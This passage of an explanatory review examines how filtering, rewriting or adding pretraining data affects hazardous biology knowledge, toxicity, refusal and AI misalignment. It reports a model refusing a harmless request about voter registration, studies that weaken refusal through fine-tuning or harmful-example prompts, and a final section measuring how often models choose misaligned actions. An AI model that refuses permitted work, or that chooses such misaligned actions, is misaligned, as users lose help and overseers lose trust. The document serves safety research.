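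The measured bias also depends on the prompt's wording. Stable Diffusion produced mostly men for "A portrait photo of an attorney" and mostly women for "A photo of an attorney at work". A researcher who used only one of these prompts could report bias toward either men or women, depending on which one they chose.

### Racial bias as datasets grew

Hateful captions were slightly more common in LAION-2B-en than in the smaller LAION-400M. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, 2023) tested whether models trained on the larger dataset were also more biased. They gave CLIP models standardized photographs of faces and eight possible labels, including "human being", "animal" and "criminal". The tendency to label Black women as criminals doubled with the larger dataset, and the tendency to label Black men as criminals rose fivefold.

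In a follow-up, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested 14 models on 597 photographs and found that the effect of dataset size varied with model size. As the dataset grew, the probability of the label "criminal" rose by 65 percent for Black men and 69 percent for Latino men in the larger models, but fell by 20 and 47 percent, respectively, in the smaller ones. The follow-up also found that models trained on the larger dataset chose "human being" more often, whereas the earlier paper had reported that they were half as likely to choose it.

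Each dataset's share of hateful captions was the same for every model trained on it, so those shares can't explain why bias rose in one group of models and fell in the other. At most, the effect of the data depended on model size.

There are also far fewer than 14 useful comparisons. Several of the models are the same model saved at slightly different times, and only three designs appear with both datasets, just one of which is large. The names of the published models also suggest that those trained on the larger dataset processed more than twice as many examples, so dataset size was not the only difference. In addition, the eight labels share a fixed total probability, so if a model becomes less likely to call a face an animal, that probability has to go to other labels, which include "criminal" as well as "human being".

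For toxic text, there is even less to go on, since the Apertus audit covered only one family of models.

### Other explanations for a correlation

Common subjects differ from rare ones in more than the number of documents. They tend to have better textbooks, clearer summaries and more translations. They can also have more possible correct answers. In Smith and colleagues' test, climate change has about 1.2 million scholarly works, so a model asked for ten references can choose the most famous. School dropout prevention in rural areas has only 32, so the model has to recall nearly a third of them. This difference may account for part of the apparent effect of frequency.

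Toxic text has similar companions, such as slang and arguments, which could make a model ruder by themselves.

Comparing whole corpora is harder still, because few large models have public training data. A correlation between corpus content and behavior has to exceed about 0.88 with five models, or 0.63 with ten, to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The models also differ in size, design and length of training. Smith and colleagues found that models with the same number of parameters could differ by up to 0.23 in reference quality, a larger gap than a hundredfold change in topic frequency would usually produce.

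Public corpora are also too similar to show much about what happens when corpora differ. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, and the correlations between these rankings ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. Udandarao and colleagues likewise found that image datasets with very different origins contained concepts in similar proportions. This similarity makes it easier to guess which facts are common in a closed corpus, but the guess may fail for hazardous facts because the developer could have filtered them out.

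Post-training also makes a model's knowledge harder to measure, because a refusal can look like ignorance. In Smith and colleagues' study, GPT-5 Nano refused to list references on biometric voter registration, a harmless topic. Refusals are likely to be far more common for hazardous subjects. Testing base models avoids this problem, but developers often keep them private.

### What developers disclose about their data

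Outside researchers could study many more models if companies published the share of hazardous content in their corpora, even without releasing the text. O'Brien and colleagues noted in August 2025 that none of the developers they cited had said exactly what or how much they filtered.

The quoted company statements are about capabilities. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. These statements are useful for judging risk, but nobody can relate them to corpus counts because the companies have not published those counts.

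Chen and colleagues at Anthropic described an experiment in which they trained models on data without certain text about weapons. Their report doesn't establish what Anthropic removed from the training data for any released Claude model. O'Brien and colleagues published their filters, data and models, so others can check that their strictest filter removed 8.42 percent of pretraining documents.

According to Wei, Siegel and Henderson in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, developers also rely on data filtering to prevent misuse of specialized open-weight models such as Evo 2, which learns from biological sequences. Filtering may be less common among developers of open language models, or just less visible. One participant in a discussion on *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* had seen little from them about it.

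The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission released a template for it in July 2025. The template covers the main sources of data and their approximate size. Providers must also describe in general terms any measures they took to remove illegal content, such as keyword lists or classifiers. They don't have to report the share of data flagged, the number of documents removed or the filter's error rates. Much hazardous content is legal, so a company could complete the template accurately without mentioning whether it had kept or removed virology papers that might help someone make a weapon.

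## Experiments that remove hazardous knowledge

The most direct way to test how flagged documents affect a model is to train one model with them and one without. Because the researchers choose what to remove, they can attribute differences between the models to the removal, which they can't safely do when comparing common and rare subjects within one corpus.

The filtered and unfiltered models need to match in everything except the filtering. A filter that removes 8 percent of a corpus leaves less text to train on, and a model might do worse for that reason alone. Researchers therefore repeat some of the remaining text or draw extra documents from a larger pool, so that both models train on the same amount. They then test both models on the removed subject, where they want the filtered model to score low, and on neighboring subjects such as ordinary biology, where they don't want its score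 to drop.

Pretraining is expensive, so researchers often train each version only once. They then can't tell how much two models would have differed by chance.

### The filters in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens from DCLM, then on 50 billion more in a midtraining stage rich in scientific papers. They wanted to remove what they call biothreat proxy knowledge, meaning biology close to weapons work but harmless enough to study openly.

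O'Brien and colleagues built a blocklist of 6,178 terms. They used a language model to extract keywords from 15,231 research papers that the WMDP team had collected as examples of hazardous knowledge, then dropped keywords that were too common in general biology papers. The list flags any document that contains at least two of its terms, which include broad ones such as "bioinformatics", "coronaviruses" and "microcephaly".

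They also trained a classifier to review the flagged documents. They don't report the pretraining share for the lower of their two thresholds.

| Filter | Pretraining documents flagged | Midtraining documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.0105 | – | 4.96% |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

An auditor could therefore report that 8.42 percent or 0.94 percent of the same corpus is hazardous biology, a ninefold difference.

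On a test set of research papers, rewritten papers and web pages, the blocklist had a precision of 44 percent and a recall of 98 percent. Neither figure is a good estimate for the whole corpus. Based on these figures, the list flagged about 69 percent of the harmless test documents, yet it flags only 8.42 percent of all documents in the corpus. The recall is probably too high. The list had already flagged every web page in the test set, so it couldn't miss any of them. Most of the other hazardous documents were likely to contain the listed terms, because they were papers from the collection that supplied the keywords, or rewrites of those papers.

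The web pages give a more useful estimate of precision. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, labeled about 75,000 flagged DCLM pages and judged only 11 percent of them to contain the targeted knowledge. If those pages were a random sample of the flagged ones, the blocklist found such knowledge in about 0.96 percent of the corpus. This is close to the 0.94 percent that the classifier flagged at a threshold of 0.5, though the classifier was trained partly on Llama's labels. Unless the blocklist missed a great deal, the prevalence is probably closer to 1 percent than to 8 percent.

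### A test that models can pass by guessing

The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 questions with four answer choices each, so random guessing scores 25 percent. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. O'Brien and colleagues also gave three larger language models the answer choices without the questions, and the models chose correctly 50 to 55 percent of the time.

They repaired the test in two ways. First, they removed the 405 questions all three models had guessed correctly, which left 868. If the models had guessed randomly and independently, we would expect only about 20 such questions. The repair is incomplete, because the published scores imply that the three models guessed 27 to 34 percent of the remaining questions correctly.

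In the other version, the model never sees the four answers together. The researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer after the question, adjust for length, and count the question as correct if the right answer is the most probable. They exclude questions that only make sense with all the choices visible, such as those with "all of the above", leaving 1,076. Because the model can't compare the answers, it has much less opportunity to use shortcuts.

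The repair reduces the measured effect of filtering. The strictest filter lowered the score on the original test by 13 points, from 52.8 to 39.9 percent, but lowered it by about 8.5 points on the 868 harder-to-guess questions. Removing biology text may also make a model worse at guessing, because even a good guess can require some background biology.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues tested four combinations of filters, using the classifier at its lower threshold. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects.

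| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Multiple choice, repaired | Answers scored separately | Average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 39.7% | 44.9% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 29.9% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist | With classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 30.4% | 44.8% |
| With classifier | With classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 43.9% |
| With classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 31.0% | 43.2% |

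All four filters cut the average by 9 to 10 points, about 60 to 67 percent of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. The filtered models did no better than chance when they couldn't compare answers. They still scored 34 to 37 percent on multiple choice, but the best of the three larger models scored about 34 percent on the same items when it saw only the answer choices, so much of the filtered models' remaining performance may be guessing.

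The filtered models might also have done badly because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions about biology. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues further trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model on about 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions. Both improved by about 2 points, and the gap between them stayed near 10 points. This is good evidence that the filtered model did worse because it lacked knowledge, rather than because it had seen too few multiple-choice questions.

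However, the keywords in the filter's blocklist came from papers in a collection that includes the sources of WMDP questions, so the blocklist should be particularly good at removing the answers to those questions. A test written by experts who used other sources might show a smaller effect.

The results are weak evidence of how the effect depends on the amount removed. Adding the classifier in midtraining almost halved the share of midtraining documents removed, from 9.36 to 4.96 percent, but changed the average score by only half a point. A score on 868 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so differences this small could be chance. The scores were also close to chance level. On the log-linear line for BLOOM, removing 98 percent of relevant documents would lower the score by about 17 points, but the unfiltered model was only 14.7 points above chance.

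A model with a much smaller flagged share would be more informative. O'Brien and colleagues trained and released one, using the classifier at a threshold of 0.5 in both stages, and EleutherAI lists it on the model card for *deep ignorance unfiltered*. If this model did as badly on WMDP as the one trained with the blocklist alone, roughly eight of every nine pretraining documents the blocklist removed would have made no difference to the score. If it did almost as well as the unfiltered model, the blocklisted documents that the classifier kept would matter a great deal, even though most of them don't look hazardous. The *Deep Ignorance* paper reports no scores for this model, so it doesn't settle which is right.

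### Facts in the prompt and later training

Filtering removes facts from a model's memory, but the model can still use those facts when somebody supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore recover much of what it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search engine could look up the facts without the model, so the model may add little.

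Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtered models relearned the missing biology much more slowly than models whose knowledge researchers had tried to suppress after pretraining. But a determined person with suitable data could train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that getting the data may be the harder part, because WMDP and its collections of papers cost over $200,000 to make.

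### A better classifier that made a worse filter

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a pretraining corpus. They scored every document with a small trained classifier, removed those above a threshold, and pretrained a model on the rest. They took the filtered data from a larger initial pool so that this model and the unfiltered baseline trained on the same number of examples.

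The filter lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Chen and colleagues describe this as a reduction of 33 percent, which they calculate from each model's lead over chance:

1. The unfiltered model was 33.7 − 25, or 8.7 points, above chance.
2. The filtered model was 30.8 − 25, or 5.8 points, above chance.
3. The lead shrank by (8.7 − 5.8) ÷ 8.7, or 33 percent.

Subtracting chance is reasonable, since a model that knows nothing still scores 25 percent. But the result is sensitive to small errors when the scores are this close to chance. Each accuracy has an uncertainty of 0.4 points. If that is a standard error, the true reduction could plausibly be from 22 to 44 percent. The calculation also assumes that a model without the relevant knowledge would score exactly 25 percent, which the shortcuts in WMDP make doubtful. If such a model would score 28 percent, the same two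 accuracies would mean a reduction of 51 percent.

Before pretraining, Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on synthetic documents. They generated the harmful documents by having a language model without the usual refusals answer WMDP questions, and the harmless ones by having a model answer ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best classifier, with an F1 of 0.96, and the small trained classifier came second with 0.94.

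The prompted classifier took too much compute to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues tried it as a second step after the small one. This removed the benefit of filtering, and the resulting models did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chance may have contributed to that small increase, but the combination clearly didn't do better than the small classifier alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that a short prompt may not capture what counts as harmful as well as labeled examples do.

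This result shows why a classifier's accuracy and its predictive validity need separate tests. A classifier can match the labels in its test set almost perfectly and still flag documents whose removal doesn't reduce the model's hazardous knowledge, especially if the test documents are unlike the corpus. Even with realistic test documents, the model may infer a removed fact from ordinary virology texts that no coder would label hazardous.

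Chen and colleagues also read some of the flagged documents and found the kind of information they wanted to remove, but they learned which filter worked only by comparing the trained models.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compares filtering whole documents with filtering individual tokens. If a page about water-saving farms contains one clause about *E. coli*, a document filter has to keep or remove the whole page, while a token filter can hide just that clause. Rathi and Radford's models were too small to have dangerous capabilities worth measuring, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology and everything else.

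They labeled tokens using a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into interpretable features. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, or if it neighbored such a token and had some medical activation itself. They then trained a smaller classifier on these labels and ran it over FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb. During pretraining, they stopped the model from learning to predict the flagged tokens. In some runs, they also replaced those tokens with a placeholder so that the model never saw them.

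The comparison used models with 521 million parameters, trained on data filtered by classifiers that were set to flag between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering caused a smaller loss of biology knowledge.

In their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing medical tokens worsened predictions of medical text as much as cutting pretraining compute by a factor of more than 7,000. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. In the kind of training they used, compute grows roughly with the square of model size, so these factors correspond to unfiltered models with about 20 million and 330 million parameters. The smallest model they trained had 61 million, so the figure of 7,000 appears to come from extending a trend line beyond the data.

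The filtered models also scored near chance on two medical exams, while their scores in unrelated subjects stayed about the same. Token filtering slightly reduced biology scores. When Rathi and Radford later trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer others, the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The model with replaced tokens learned the distinction better than the unfiltered model did.

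Rathi and Radford state that their classifier looks for medical content, although they want to remove text that improves medical ability. Some flagged text has little influence on the model, and some influential text contains no medical facts. More accurate classifiers produced more effective filters in their experiments, but not in Anthropic's. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering is highly sensitive to label errors, and that a poor classifier works best at a low threshold, where it misses less of the target text but removes more harmless text.

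### Filtering and model size

Rathi and Radford found that filtering has a larger effect on larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same for models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They used text about virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, along with code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with model size on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others.

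Their filter had almost no labeling errors because they assembled each subject from known sources and left it out of the training data. This makes the size effect easier to interpret, but a developer filtering a web crawl doesn't have these labels. When Roland and colleagues labeled only part of the data, filtering removed much less of a capability than their own method did, which confines each sensitive subject to a part of the model that developers can switch off.

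They also ran a small experiment with synthetic children's stories, in which they trained a model without any stories in the category "A Deadline or Time Limit". It still predicted stories in that category as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 65 percent of its training, presumably because stories on other themes had taught it most of the relevant language. The effect of removing a subject therefore depends on how much the remaining text overlaps with it, which the flagged share doesn't measure.

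A widening gap means that the filtered model improves more slowly with size than its unfiltered counterpart. The filtered model's absolute level of knowledge can still rise as it gets larger, and that level also matters for judging risk. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as unresolved whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need increasingly extensive filtering.

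Filtering looks less effective after further training. *DETER* (2026) describes models with up to 1.03 billion parameters trained on FineWeb-Edu after a filter had removed the most medical 20 percent. The largest filtered model matched its unfiltered counterpart at predicting medical papers after further training on medical text equal to less than 0.001 percent of its pretraining tokens. *Deep Ignorance* reports slow relearning, but the two studies measure different things. A model can get much better at predicting medical papers by learning how they are written, without learning enough facts to pass an exam.

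### Protein models and a nearly exact count

All the language studies except Roland and colleagues' depend on imperfect classifiers, so classification errors could explain a weak relation between the share of hazardous text and its effect on the model. Protein models avoid most of this problem. They train on amino acid sequences, and public databases record which organism each sequence comes from, so researchers can count viral proteins almost exactly.

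In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters after removing nested sets of sequences from the pretraining data. The sets ranged from proteins of viruses that infect humans (0.11 percent of the entries) to all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8 percent). The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, published the study in October 2026.

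The main test hides parts of a protein and measures how well the model fills them in. Removing viral proteins from the training data made every model worse at filling in viral proteins and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Another test compares a model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements of their effects. The correlation between the two fell by a statistically clear amount only in the two largest models, by 0.07 at 650 million parameters and by 0.12 at 3 billion.

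As models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. The filtered models thus improved about 36 percent as much, although the uncertainty is wide (13 to 60 percent). For proteins from other organisms, the correlation rose by about 0.23 in both groups.

The study also provides the clearest evidence on how the effect depends on the amount removed. At 650 million parameters, removing proteins of human-infecting viruses raised the error on viral proteins by 0.102 nats, a unit of prediction error. The broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries but raised the error by 0.161 nats, only 1.6 times as much. If the effect had grown in proportion to the number of entries removed, the error would have risen by 4.3 nats, more than the total error of a model that guesses at random among the 20 common amino acids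 (about 3 nats).

This seems to be because some sequences matter far more than others. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78 percent of the performance loss in the largest model trained without viral proteins. The unfiltered models also performed best on this family, which left more room for a drop. For the family that includes influenza, removing the data barely changed the ranking of mutations. These proportions depend partly on which viruses the test includes, but they show that even a nearly exact count of sequences can be a poor predictor of how much removing them affects a model.

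Training the filtered models on viral sequences restored most of the lost ability. For the 3-billion-parameter model, matching the unfiltered model on the main test took $47 to $79 of computing. The cost rose with model size but was low for every model. Most of the relevant sequences are public. Wei and colleagues also found that filtering offers limited protection for biological models.

Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and for less time than the model family's original developers did. The effects of filtering were still growing when training ended, so longer training might have increased them. The researchers also caution that their tests measure ability with viral proteins, and that nobody has established how such scores translate into biological risk.

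### Can a flagged share forecast the effect?

These experiments show that removing text about a subject can lower a model's scores on that subject. They are much weaker evidence that the flagged share of a corpus can predict how far the scores will fall.

| Study | Subject removed | Share removed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology near weapons work | 8.42% of pretraining documents | Average WMDP score from 39.7% to about 30% |
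| Chen and colleagues | Weapons text | Not published | WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8% |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 3 to 50% of tokens | Error on medical text rises with the share |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Proteins of human-infecting viruses | 0.11% of entries | Error up 0.102 nats |
| Maiwald and colleagues | All viral proteins and close relatives | 4.8% of entries | Error up 0.161 nats |

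The effects are in different units and concern different subjects, so a trend line fitted across the studies would mean little. Two of the studies varied the share of text removed within one design. In Maiwald and colleagues' study, a 42-fold difference in that share produced a modest difference in effect. In Rathi and Radford's, removing a larger share meant lowering the threshold for removal. The additional text removed at each step was therefore less clearly medical, and doubling the share did not double the amount of clearly medical text removed.

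To test a forecast properly, researchers would remove known fractions of the same kind of text at random, perhaps 50, 90 and 99 percent. They would predict the scores from the amount that remained, then train several models at each level. The log-linear relation gives a prediction for facts, but O'Brien and colleagues removed too much text from the training data of all four filtered models to test it. They also replaced some of the removed documents with related science, which could keep scores higher than removal alone would.

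### From test scores to dangerous capability

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that serious biological work may require skills that WMDP doesn't test, such as interpreting images or using tools over many steps. Their models were also weak for their size. The unfiltered model scored 52.8 percent on the full biology test, compared with 72.4 percent for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has only slightly more parameters but was trained on far more text. The experiments therefore can't show how often a stronger model would infer the missing facts.

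The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering is effective against some unwanted capabilities and shows promise for making open models harder to misuse. It also lists difficulties, including high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality.

Anthropic has become more skeptical of filtering. According to a member of its safeguards staff, the company found that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had relatively small effects on a model's capabilities in those areas. Making a model truly unhelpful there would probably have required removing a very broad range of chemistry and biology, which would have done serious harm to legitimate scientific work. The company also expects filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research online. It prefers classifiers that monitor what users ask and what the model answers.

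O'Brien replied that outsiders can't evaluate this without knowing how Anthropic filtered the data, which tests it used and whether it replaced the removed documents with harmless science. In O'Brien's experience, such replacement prevents most of the damage to a model's knowledge of ordinary biology. O'Brien also proposed that developers pretrain one model on filtered data for general use, then train a copy of it on the removed text for use by registered scientists.

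The disagreement arises partly because developers release their models in different ways. Anthropic runs its models on its own servers, so it can block dangerous answers that a model could otherwise give. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't rely on such a block, because users can remove it, so even imperfect filtering of the training data may be one of the few protections available.

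## Experiments on toxicity, refusal and AI misconduct

Base models produce more abusive text when their pretraining corpus contains more of it. This correlation is weaker after post-training, and in some experiments it reverses, so the model pretrained on more abusive text produces less. Measuring the amount of abusive text in a corpus may therefore predict how a base model behaves but give a misleading picture of the assistant built from it.

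### What early filtering experiments found

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al., 2021) reported that filtering a corpus with Perspective lowered the toxicity of a model's output, at least by Perspective's own scores. The models also got worse at predicting text about marginalized groups and text in their dialects. Toxicity classifiers often wrongly flag such text, so the filter had probably removed a lot of it.

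Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, found that removing toxic documents reduced toxic output but also made models worse at identifying toxic text. Fine-tuning weakened the effects of such pretraining data choices but did not eliminate them.

If filtering makes a model worse at recognizing harmful content, it could also weaken refusal, because an assistant has to recognize a harmful request before it can refuse it. Filtering might therefore make a base model's output less toxic but the finished assistant easier to misuse.

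### Adding abuse to a clean corpus

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this by adding toxic text to the pretraining data of OLMo models with 1 billion parameters. They started with about 20 billion tokens of C4 and added posts from the anonymous forum 4chan in six doses, from 0 to 25 percent. They kept the amount of C4 constant and trained two models at each dose.

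They then had the models continue 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, and scored the continuations from 0 to 100 with Perspective. ToxiGen includes attacks on 13 demographic groups as well as harmless text. RealToxicityPrompts is the set of sentence openings that Gehman and colleagues published. The table compares the models trained without 4chan data to those trained with 10 percent 4chan data.

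| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
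| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse ones. For steering, the researchers find a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguishes toxic from harmless text. They then push the activity away from toxicity as the model writes, without changing its parameters.

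Without treatment, the 4chan models were clearly more toxic than the clean models. After any of the treatments, they were less toxic than clean models treated the same way, slightly so after supervised fine-tuning and much more so after DPO. The benefit was greatest at 10 to 15 percent 4chan data and shrank at higher percentages.

Steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary web text, and comparing the models at full strength overstates the 4chan models' advantage. Strong steering raised their prediction error from 2.62 to 3.23, but raised the clean models' error only from 2.60 to 2.88. With medium steering, the 4chan models had an error of 2.85, close to that of the strongly steered clean models. At these settings, the 4chan models scored 8.2 on ToxiGen against 19.8 for the clean models, but 14.3 on RealToxicityPrompts against 13.3, so their advantage is clear on only one of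 the two tests. The DPO result is more convincing because the errors were almost the same (2.73 and 2.71).

### A clearer representation of toxicity

Li and colleagues explain the result by how models store concepts. A model can represent a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activity. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. They call the largest overlap a concept has with any other its entanglement:

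entanglement of concept i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

Here each v is a direction of length 1, so the value runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same direction or its opposite). Suppose the directions for toxicity and informal speech are similar, with an overlap of 0.8. Pushing the model away from toxicity then also pushes it 0.8 times as far away from informal speech, and it may start to write stiffly. If the overlap were 0.2, the push away from informal speech would be a quarter as large.

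The first experiment used a tiny transformer that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. When one group of features was rare in the training data, those features were more entangled than the rest. Adding data for them lowered their entanglement to about the average of the others.

They couldn't measure entanglement this way in the 1-billion-parameter models, which have too many unknown concepts. Instead, they trained a simple classifier on the activity of each attention head, a small component that moves information between tokens, to identify toxic text. Average accuracy was about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points higher in the model trained on 25 percent 4chan data than in the clean one. The difference is small, but the 4chan model also had more heads with especially high accuracy, which matters because steering uses only 30 heads.

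The evidence fits the proposed mechanism but doesn't rule out others. 4chan posts differ from web pages in slang, length and argumentativeness as well as toxicity, and the experiment didn't include a model trained on a politer forum, so some of the benefit might come from training on more informal writing of any kind. The clean corpus also contained some toxic text.

The change of sign is a serious problem for predicting behavior from a count of toxic pages. The shares of Common Crawl and C4 that Mendu and colleagues flagged as toxic differ by 2 percentage points. If 4chan posts were equivalent to flagged pages, and toxicity changed linearly between the 0 and 10 percent doses, this gap would raise a base model's score on RealToxicityPrompts by about 3 points and lower the score after DPO by about the same amount.

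### Filtering, rewriting and examples of refusal

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues measured refusal directly, in models with 1.7 billion parameters. Two classifiers scored each document from 0 (safe) to 5, and the higher score counted. The researchers then tried several ways of dealing with documents that scored above 0:

- They removed them, leaving only text with a score of 0.
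- They had a language model rewrite documents with scores of 1 to 3 so that the text explained what was harmful. One example turns a web page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racist violence to a child.
- They turned the worst documents, with scores of 4 and 5, into conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and receives a polite refusal.
- They turned those conversations into articles about why the requests were wrong, which they call moral education.

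All the models later received instruction training that included examples of refusal. After this training, they almost never complied with harmful requests from four public test sets, whatever their pretraining data. Differences between the models appeared after further fine-tuning on grade-school math problems, which contain nothing harmful but are known to weaken refusal.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered after math fine-tuning |
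|---|---|
| Original text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model comply slightly more often. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. But 5 points is a modest difference, and some of it could be random variation between pretraining runs. The filter also kept only documents that both classifiers scored 0, so it must have removed a lot of history, news and medicine that touched on sensitive subjects. Rewriting put many of these subjects back, which may be part of why it helped.

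The corpora in the lower rows each have something added, so those rows don't measure the effect of having less harmful text. All four altered corpora contain less raw harmful text than the original, but one of the resulting models complied more often than the original model and three complied less often. The share of hazardous text would not have predicted this order.

The best result came from marking harmful text instead of hiding it. During pretraining, the researchers inserted a warning marker at random points in harmful passages. When the finished model wrote an answer, the software discarded possible continuations if the model predicted that the marker would follow them. Compliance fell to 8.4 percent. When the researchers introduced the marker only during instruction training, compliance was about 30 percent after the math problems.

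Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) continued this work in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using models of the same size pretrained on 600 billion tokens. The models trained only on safe text until the rewritten text and refusals were added, after 0, 20 or 60 percent of training, or never. With ordinary text generation, the base model that saw only safe text was the least safe, and those that switched after 20 or 60 percent were the safest. After math fine-tuning, switching at about 20 percent worked best. With the warning marker, including the rewritten text and refusals from the start worked better.

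This supports adding rewritten text and refusals, but it provides little evidence about filtering, because none of the four models was trained on the original unfiltered text. Safety also didn't simply increase with the amount of added safety text. The model that switched at the beginning saw the most but was not the safest under ordinary generation.

### A retest of the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues tested two of Maini and colleagues' instruction-trained models, one trained on ordinary data and the other on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They sent each model 250 harmful requests under several kinds of pressure and used a language model to grade the answers.

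The filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one to further fine-tuning on harmful examples, and it was substantially more vulnerable to prompts that contained them. The two models did about equally well on general tests, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the vulnerability. Post-training defenses that disrupt a model's internal processing of harmful requests worked on both.

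The grader scored answers on whether they were correct and specific as well as on whether the model had tried to comply, so a model that agreed to everything but gave useless answers would look fairly safe. O'Brien and colleagues also warn against assuming that larger models would behave the same way. Still, the retest gives no reason to expect toxicity filtering to protect a model whose weights are public.

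### Text about misconduct by AI systems

Tice and colleagues asked whether models pretrained on stories and research about misbehaving AIs misbehave more themselves. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. They trained one on ordinary data and another on data without the documents their AI word list flagged. For the other two, they added synthetic documents equal to about 1 percent of the training tokens. In one model's synthetic documents, an AI in a high-stakes situation chooses the harmful action, and in the other model's, it chooses the good one.

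They based these documents on 2,671 of their 4,174 test questions and kept the remaining 1,503, drawn from a textbook, to check whether the effects carried over to questions the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each base model picked the misaligned answer when told that it was an AI assistant.

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
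| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| 1% misconduct documents added | 51% | 40% |
| 1% good-conduct documents added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give the misaligned answer half the time. The ordinary model gave it 45 percent of the time, slightly less than chance. Adding documents about misconduct raised this to 51 percent, which seems more to have removed a weak tendency towards good conduct than to have created a tendency towards bad conduct. The added documents made no difference on the textbook questions.

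Filtering had a larger effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. But the word list removed general discussion of AI along with stories about misconduct, so we can't tell which removal mattered. The good-conduct documents had by far the largest effect. Adding them removed none of the natural text about misconduct, so a count of that text would have been the same for the models at 9 percent and 45 percent.

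Some of this persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on good-conduct documents picked the misaligned answer 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The model pretrained on misconduct documents was also less misaligned than the ordinary one, which resembles what Li and colleagues found with 4chan. Timing mattered less than one might expect. Adding good-conduct documents throughout pretraining gave a misalignment rate of 13.2 percent after post-training, while adding a tenth as many at the very end gave 15.2 percent.

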